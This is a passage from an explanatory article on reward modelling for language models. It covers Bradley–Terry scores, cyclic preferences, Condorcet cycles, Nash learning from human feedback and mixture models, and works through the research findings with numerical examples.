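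The method works well for training. It matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and could do so with up to 90% fewer examples of desirable answers. It is still used; *MR-Align* (2025) applies it to the factual accuracy of reasoning models. But its success is weak evidence about human preferences. The "gains" and "losses" are changes in a language model's probabilities, and nobody checked whether people value answers relative to that reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that a much cruder method, which gave preferred answers a reward of +1 and rejected ones −1, performed as well as DPO on all but the largest model they tested. They conclude that no single loss of this kind is best everywhere.

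### When the right order is enough

Many of these objections concern the size of the gaps, which a developer may not need to get right. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the correct order, since any increasing transformation of the true reward picks out the same best answer. They show that the Bradley–Terry model can do this, and so can an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer will win. They compared such methods in more than 12,000 experimental set-ups.

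The argument holds when the developer uses the scores only to choose the top-ranked answer. In *best-of-N* selection, the language model writes N answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that the result depends only on how the answers rank. The argument also holds for training without a penalty if the model can learn the best answer to each prompt separately, because it will then always give the top-scoring answer.

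With the usual penalty, the gaps between scores matter, because ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model originally gives A, B and C equally often, and β is 1. The table uses two sets of scores from the gamble example, both of which put A, B and C in the same order.

| Answer | Best of four | Trained on gaps of 2.20 and 1.39 | Trained on gaps of 1.10 and 1.39 |
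|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 88% | 71% |
| B | 19% | 10% | 24% |
| C | 1% | 2% | 6% |

Developers can adjust β if all the gaps are too large or too small, but no choice of β corrects their relative sizes.

Some experiments support a relaxed attitude toward inconsistent comparisons. In those by Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. Answers from people were usually only slightly less useful than answers from a program that never made mistakes. But these tasks had a true reward, such as the robot's speed, that the annotators could see. There may be no such reward when people judge which of two essays is better.

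Even the order can be wrong when some comparisons are easier than others. The child in the earlier example could not decide between the plain bicycle and the pony, but nearly always chose the bicycle with a bell over the plain one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks the pony well above the plain bicycle and predicts that the child will choose it 63% of the time. The plain bicycle gets a low score because it loses so often to the nearly identical one with a bell. A language model's answer could be ranked too low in the same way if annotators often compare it with a slightly improved version of itself.

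## Do human judgments of AI outputs form cycles, and what do the alternatives gain?

A better noise model could repair the ranking in the example of the bicycles and the pony, because the child has a stable utility for every option. It will not help if people's judgments of AI answers form true cycles, because giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce a cycle. Several groups of machine-learning researchers therefore want to replace the single score.

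The strength of their case depends on where the cycles come from. If a single annotator prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, that person has no utility function over the answers. If the cycle appears in the majorities of pooled annotators, each annotator could still have a consistent ranking, so the cycle shows only that no utility function fits the majorities. If a developer uses a language model in place of annotators, cycles in its judgments are evidence about the model.

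### What the critics of the single score cite

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites Tversky's gambling experiment as evidence that people's preferences can be intransitive, and illustrates the idea with rock-paper-scissors and an imagined circle of preferences among apples, bananas and cherries. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work and also cites Tversky, along with an article about dice that beat one another in a circle. But most of Tversky's cycles were no longer significant once statisticians used the correct test, and cycles among dice aren't evidence about people's preferences. Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries are better evidence that some people choose in cycles, but they designed those lotteries to produce cycles, and we can't assume that people judge essays in the same way.

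To find a cycle in one annotator's judgments, a researcher needs that person to compare all three pairs from a set of three answers. The annotator also has to judge each pair more than once, because occasional slips alone can produce cycles.

A very large dataset can contain hardly any judgments that could form a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions. Over 95% of these must come from a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts, because the other two sources hold only about 50,000 comparisons between them. The collection's makers inferred preferences from readers' votes, counting one post as preferred to another if it appeared later but had a higher score. Because the preferred post always has the higher score, the preferences inferred for a question can't form a cycle, even if the readers'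 actual preferences did. One of the other sources consists of conversations in which a person chose between two answers, and a single pair can't form a cycle either.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on cyclic data, but they constructed the cycles themselves. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4, not people, rated answers for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. They then looked for sets of three answers that would form a cycle if the criterion changed from pair to pair. The following made-up ratings show how this works.

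| Answer | Honesty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 4 |

Suppose three AI answers rank C, A, B on honesty and B, C, A on helpfulness, from best to worst. If a researcher compares A with B on honesty, B with C on helpfulness, and C with A on honesty, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This cycle appears only because the researcher switches criteria between comparisons. Someone who judges every pair on just one of the criteria gets the corresponding ranking above, and someone who adds up the ratings on both ranks the answers C, B, A.

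On four datasets built this way, with 216 to 363 examples each, the new model predicted every preference correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. No ranking can agree with more than two of the three preferences in a three-way cycle, so the Bradley–Terry model could not have done well. The test shows that the new model can learn a cycle, but it does not measure how often people's judgments form one. Huang and colleagues built their cyclic test data in the same way, with each answer beating another on a different criterion. In some sets they added a fourth answer that beat the other three on all the criteria.

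Zhang and colleagues also give two examples that they say are cyclic under unchanged criteria. In one, three answers describe an arts centre in Mississippi. They say that A is more accurate than B, that "some evaluators" prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, and that "others" prefer C to A because C is more thorough. If different people hold these preferences, no individual's preferences need be cyclic. The paper doesn't report how many evaluators held each preference, so we can't tell whether the majority preferences form a cycle either. The four ratings listed for each answer add up to 17 for C, 14 for A and 13 for B, which ranks the answers without a cycle.

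### Majorities that form a cycle

There is a stronger theoretical argument for cycles in pooled judgments. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask when answers can be scored so that if more than half of the annotators prefer one answer to another, it gets the higher score. This requires less than the Bradley–Terry model does, because the gaps between scores can be any size. If there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. Social-choice theorists call such a cycle a *Condorcet cycle*.

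If every pair of outputs has a winner, checking for cycles of three is enough to detect any cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle.

Liu and colleagues assume that every annotator has a strict ranking of all the answers, which rules out cycles within a person. Any cycle in their model must therefore come from pooling different annotators' rankings. With three answers, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle. They prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows, even with only three annotators.

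A simple calculation shows why, if we assume that three annotators rank the answers completely at random. For any three answers, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of them (5.6%) produce a cycle. Now divide a longer list of answers into separate groups of three. Each group has its own 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the chance that at least one group has a cycle is

1 − (17/18)^(number of groups).

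The chance that at least one group forms a cycle is 44% for 30 answers, 85% for 99 and 99.7% for 300. The chance of any cycle is higher, because cycles can also involve answers from different groups. But the average share of triples that are cyclic stays at 5.6%, however many answers there are. A single cyclic triple out of millions can keep a score from matching every majority.

Random rankings are unrealistic, since some answers are better than others. Liu and colleagues therefore prove a similar result for what they call the Luce model. Each answer has a positive weight. An annotator ranks the answers by picking a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picking each next answer from the rest in the same way. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, a cycle again becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. How fast this happens depends on those bounds and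 on the number of annotators.

Under the Luce model, the cycles come from asking only a few people. The probability that an annotator ranks x above y follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the weights as the strengths. In a large population, majorities would therefore follow the weights, with no cycles, and a reward model could describe the population perfectly. If three answers have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the majorities among three annotators form a cycle 3.3% of the time, compared with less than one in a million among 301 annotators. So the theorem shows that no score can match every majority within a small panel when there are very many answers, but not that reward models must misrepresent the people from whom the panel was drawn.

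Real populations need not follow the Luce model. If people divide equally among three rankings like those of Jim's adviser, asking more people will not remove the cycle. Whether people divide like this over AI answers is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues cite one real case, a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard of Danish voters' preferences among candidates for prime minister.

### Cycles in language models' own choices

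Repeated comparisons provide direct evidence for language models. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to compare every pair from sets of 50 items. The questions were which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers worded each question in four ways, presented each pair in both orders, and took repeated samples.

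Some of the models' majority choices formed cycles. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. But Chawla and colleagues mainly measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which are easier to produce than cycles. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, 5.7% of all triples and 13.8% of those that included Denver violated the condition.

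For nearly every model and task, the violations were larger than a single ranking would produce with noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every item. They remained significant when the researchers held the wording and order of the questions fixed. Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single utility with noise can explain the choices, but their test covers only this kind of noise. A stable utility with other kinds of noise can produce the same violations, as in the example of the bicycles and the pony. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish correlated noise from multiple rankings.

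Intransitive judgments also cause practical problems. Xu and colleagues, cited by Chawla and colleagues, found that when a language model judges other models against a baseline, their ranking can depend on the choice of baseline. Other researchers treat such inconsistencies as noise, as Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did in *Utility Engineering* (2025) when they fitted Thurstonian utilities to language models' own choices.

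### A policy that no rival beats

A developer who thinks majorities form cycles needs an aim other than the highest score. In 2024 Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, which replaces the reward model with a model that predicts how often people would choose one of two answers over the other. The aim is to find a policy, meaning a probability of giving each answer, that no other policy beats more than half the time. If two players each used such a policy, neither could gain by switching, so game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*.

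Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 40% rank them C, A, B, and 20% rank them B, C, A. Then 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A policy of always giving A loses to C 60% of the time, and policies of always giving B or always giving C lose to A and B respectively. The equilibrium must therefore mix the answers so that each answer wins half the time against the mixture.

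Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the policy gives answers A, B and C. A beats B 80% of the time and C 40% of the time, which is 30 points above half and 10 points below, so A breaks even against the policy when 0.3b = 0.1c. B beats A 20% of the time and C 60% of the time, so it breaks even when 0.3a = 0.1c. This means that a and b are equal and c is three times as large as either, so the policy gives A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%.

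| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Wins against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair would rank A first, because A has the highest average win rate against the other two. Training without a penalty for changing the language model would then make it produce A every time.

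The Nash policy isn't obviously better. Suppose people get 2 units of utility from their favourite answer, 1 from the next and 0 from the last. Always giving A then yields an average of 1.2 units, compared with 1.0 for the Nash policy. The Nash policy also gives B a fifth of the time, even though 80% of people would rather have A. The policy protects the developer against losing a head-to-head comparison with a rival system, which may matter commercially but is a different aim from satisfying users.

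When one answer beats every other by majority, the Nash equilibrium is always to give that answer. Liu and colleagues prove this and give an example with four answers. Three form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the Nash policy never gives the other three. In an earlier example, the Bradley–Terry model ranked B above A although 60% of people preferred A to everything else. Nash learning would choose A there, which also had the higher average utility. But it would not help the low-income students who wanted to know about Pell Grants, because 80% of users preferred answers without that information.

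Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that Nash learning preserves minority preferences, because an answer that beats all others becomes rare as the number of answers, n, grows. With three annotators, the chance that such an answer exists falls roughly as 1/√n. With many annotators, the rate approaches 1/n. This result again applies to a panel of fixed size. In a large population that follows the Luce model, the answer with the largest weight beats every other, and the Nash policy would give only that answer.

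A developer can't solve these equations for every answer a language model might write, so training approaches the equilibrium step by step. In the version that Huang and colleagues adapted:

1. The language model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. A preference model estimates each answer's average win rate against the model's current answers.
3. Training raises the probability of answers that win more than half the time and lowers the probability of the others.
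4. The updated language model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

If the three answers in the example start out equally common, A wins 57% of the time, C 50% and B 43%, so A becomes more common. But C beats A, so C then starts to win more often. The policy can cycle like this for a long time. Huang and colleagues prove that the average of the policies over all rounds approaches the equilibrium, but in their experiments they ran three rounds and tested the model from each round, not the average, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the models they tested.

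### Models that score pairs

A preference model that takes two answers as input together can represent any cycle, but it takes more computation. For five answers, a reward model computes five scores, while a pair model has ten pairs to compare, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. The pair model's prediction can also change with the order of the two answers.

Zhang and colleagues designed their *general preference model* to avoid both problems. It gives each answer several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, each answer has two numbers, (s, t), and the log-odds of choosing x over y are

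s(x)t(y) − t(x)s(y).

Swapping the answers only reverses the sign, so their order no longer affects which one the formula favors. If t is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, s(x) − s(y). But if the pairs of numbers place three answers at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, each answer beats the next one around the circle with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. With enough numbers per answer, the formula can reproduce any pattern of preferences between pairs of answers.

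Huang and colleagues found a weakness in this design. With two numbers per answer, an answer beats only those within half a turn ahead of it on the circle. Three answers that form a cycle never all fit within half a turn, so no fourth answer can beat all three. Using more numbers helps, but for any fixed quantity of numbers, there are still cycles in which no other answer can beat every member. Their *hybrid reward-cyclic model* solves this by adding an ordinary Bradley–Terry score to the cyclic part. An answer with a high enough score then beats everything in the cycle.

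### Gains on real comparisons

Both teams also trained their models on about 80,000 preference pairs not built to be cyclic, then tested them on RewardBench or its successor, RewardBench 2. These benchmarks measure how often a model picks the answer the benchmark's makers consider better.

| Benchmark and language model | Source | Bradley–Terry | Best general preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9% | 82.3% |
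| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.5% | 91.1% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 55.9% | 56.4% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | Huang and colleagues | 70.1% | 70.1% |

The one large gain, 7.4 points, shrank to 1.2 points when Huang and colleagues retrained all the models. At matching sizes, the general preference model scored about the same in both papers, so most of the original gain seems to have come from a weak Bradley–Terry baseline. Both papers also highlighted the best result from several sizes of the new models, which slightly favours those models.

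On RewardBench 2, the hybrid model beat the best alternative by 1.2 points with Gemma and 0.9 points with Llama. Differences of this size may not mean much, since the larger Llama version's average score rose by 0.6 points when Huang and colleagues removed a component meant to stabilise it.

Even a reliable gain on these benchmarks would not be evidence of cycles. A model that gives each answer a single score can get a perfect result on a test of choosing the better of two answers, or the one correct answer out of four. The more flexible models may instead do better because they are easier to train or can fit the data more closely.

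The effects on trained language models are mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model with each kind of preference model, and another language model judged the results against GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The general preference model led to a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. But it also led to longer answers, which language-model judges tend to favour. In the most extreme case, the average answer grew from 1,969 to 3,249 tokens. When the win rates were adjusted for length, the general preference model did worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

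Huang and colleagues report that their hybrid model, with Gemma as the preference model, led to a win rate of 46.8% on a set of hard prompts, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry and 42.1% for the general preference model. Part of this gain came from a training schedule that changes the balance between the ranking part and the cyclic part of the score. Their experiments with this schedule suggest that the ranking part contributes most to performance.

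| Weight on the ranking part, then the cyclic part (round 1) | Same weights (round 3) | Win rate after round 3, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 1.58 and 0.42 | 41.9% |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 40.6% |
| 0 and 2 | 0.42 and 1.58 | 38.7% |

The best schedule gave the cyclic part no weight in the first round and about a fifth of the total weight in the last. The cyclic part may not be purely cyclic, because the two parts separate cleanly only if the numbers that represent the answers average to zero, and Huang and colleagues found that they did not.

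### Several rankings instead of one

If cycles come from pooling people who disagree, a developer can model the disagreement directly. Chawla and colleagues do this with a *mixture Bradley–Terry model*. For each choice, the model draws one of up to five sets of scores. It then either picks an option at random, with a probability that differs between the sets, or follows the Bradley–Terry formula for that set. The mixture can produce a majority cycle even though each set of scores is transitive.

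They describe the result by its effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 3 if three rankings share it equally. In general, it is

e^(−Σ w ln w),

where the w are the rankings' weights.

Chawla and colleagues applied the model to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should sacrifice. They found 2.57 effective rankings (95% interval 2.48–2.67). The largest, with 59% of the weight, prioritizes children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, prioritizes doctors, executives and law-abiding people over children and pregnant women. The remaining 15% has no such clear interpretation. A single score fitted to these choices would hide a substantial minority view.

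The answers are pooled from many people, so the weights don't show what any one person prefers. The split also depends on the assumption that each ranking follows the Bradley–Terry formula. On simulated data that met this assumption, the method recovered up to four rankings well.

For language models, the mixture usually predicted choices between unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking. The gains were largest for the half-life and Moral Machine questions, and small or absent for city populations and jokes. The extra rankings can improve prediction without representing different values. OLMo 3 7B had 4.86 effective rankings of American cities by population, a question with one correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. In these cases, the extra rankings describe errors that affect some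 items more than others, and similar errors could explain part of the human mixture.

With a mixture, the developer also has to decide which ranking to use. In the example with three groups of users, a developer who knew each user's group could give everyone their favourite answer, for an average of 2 units of utility instead of the 1.2 from always giving A. A developer who couldn't tell the groups apart would still have to choose one policy for all users.
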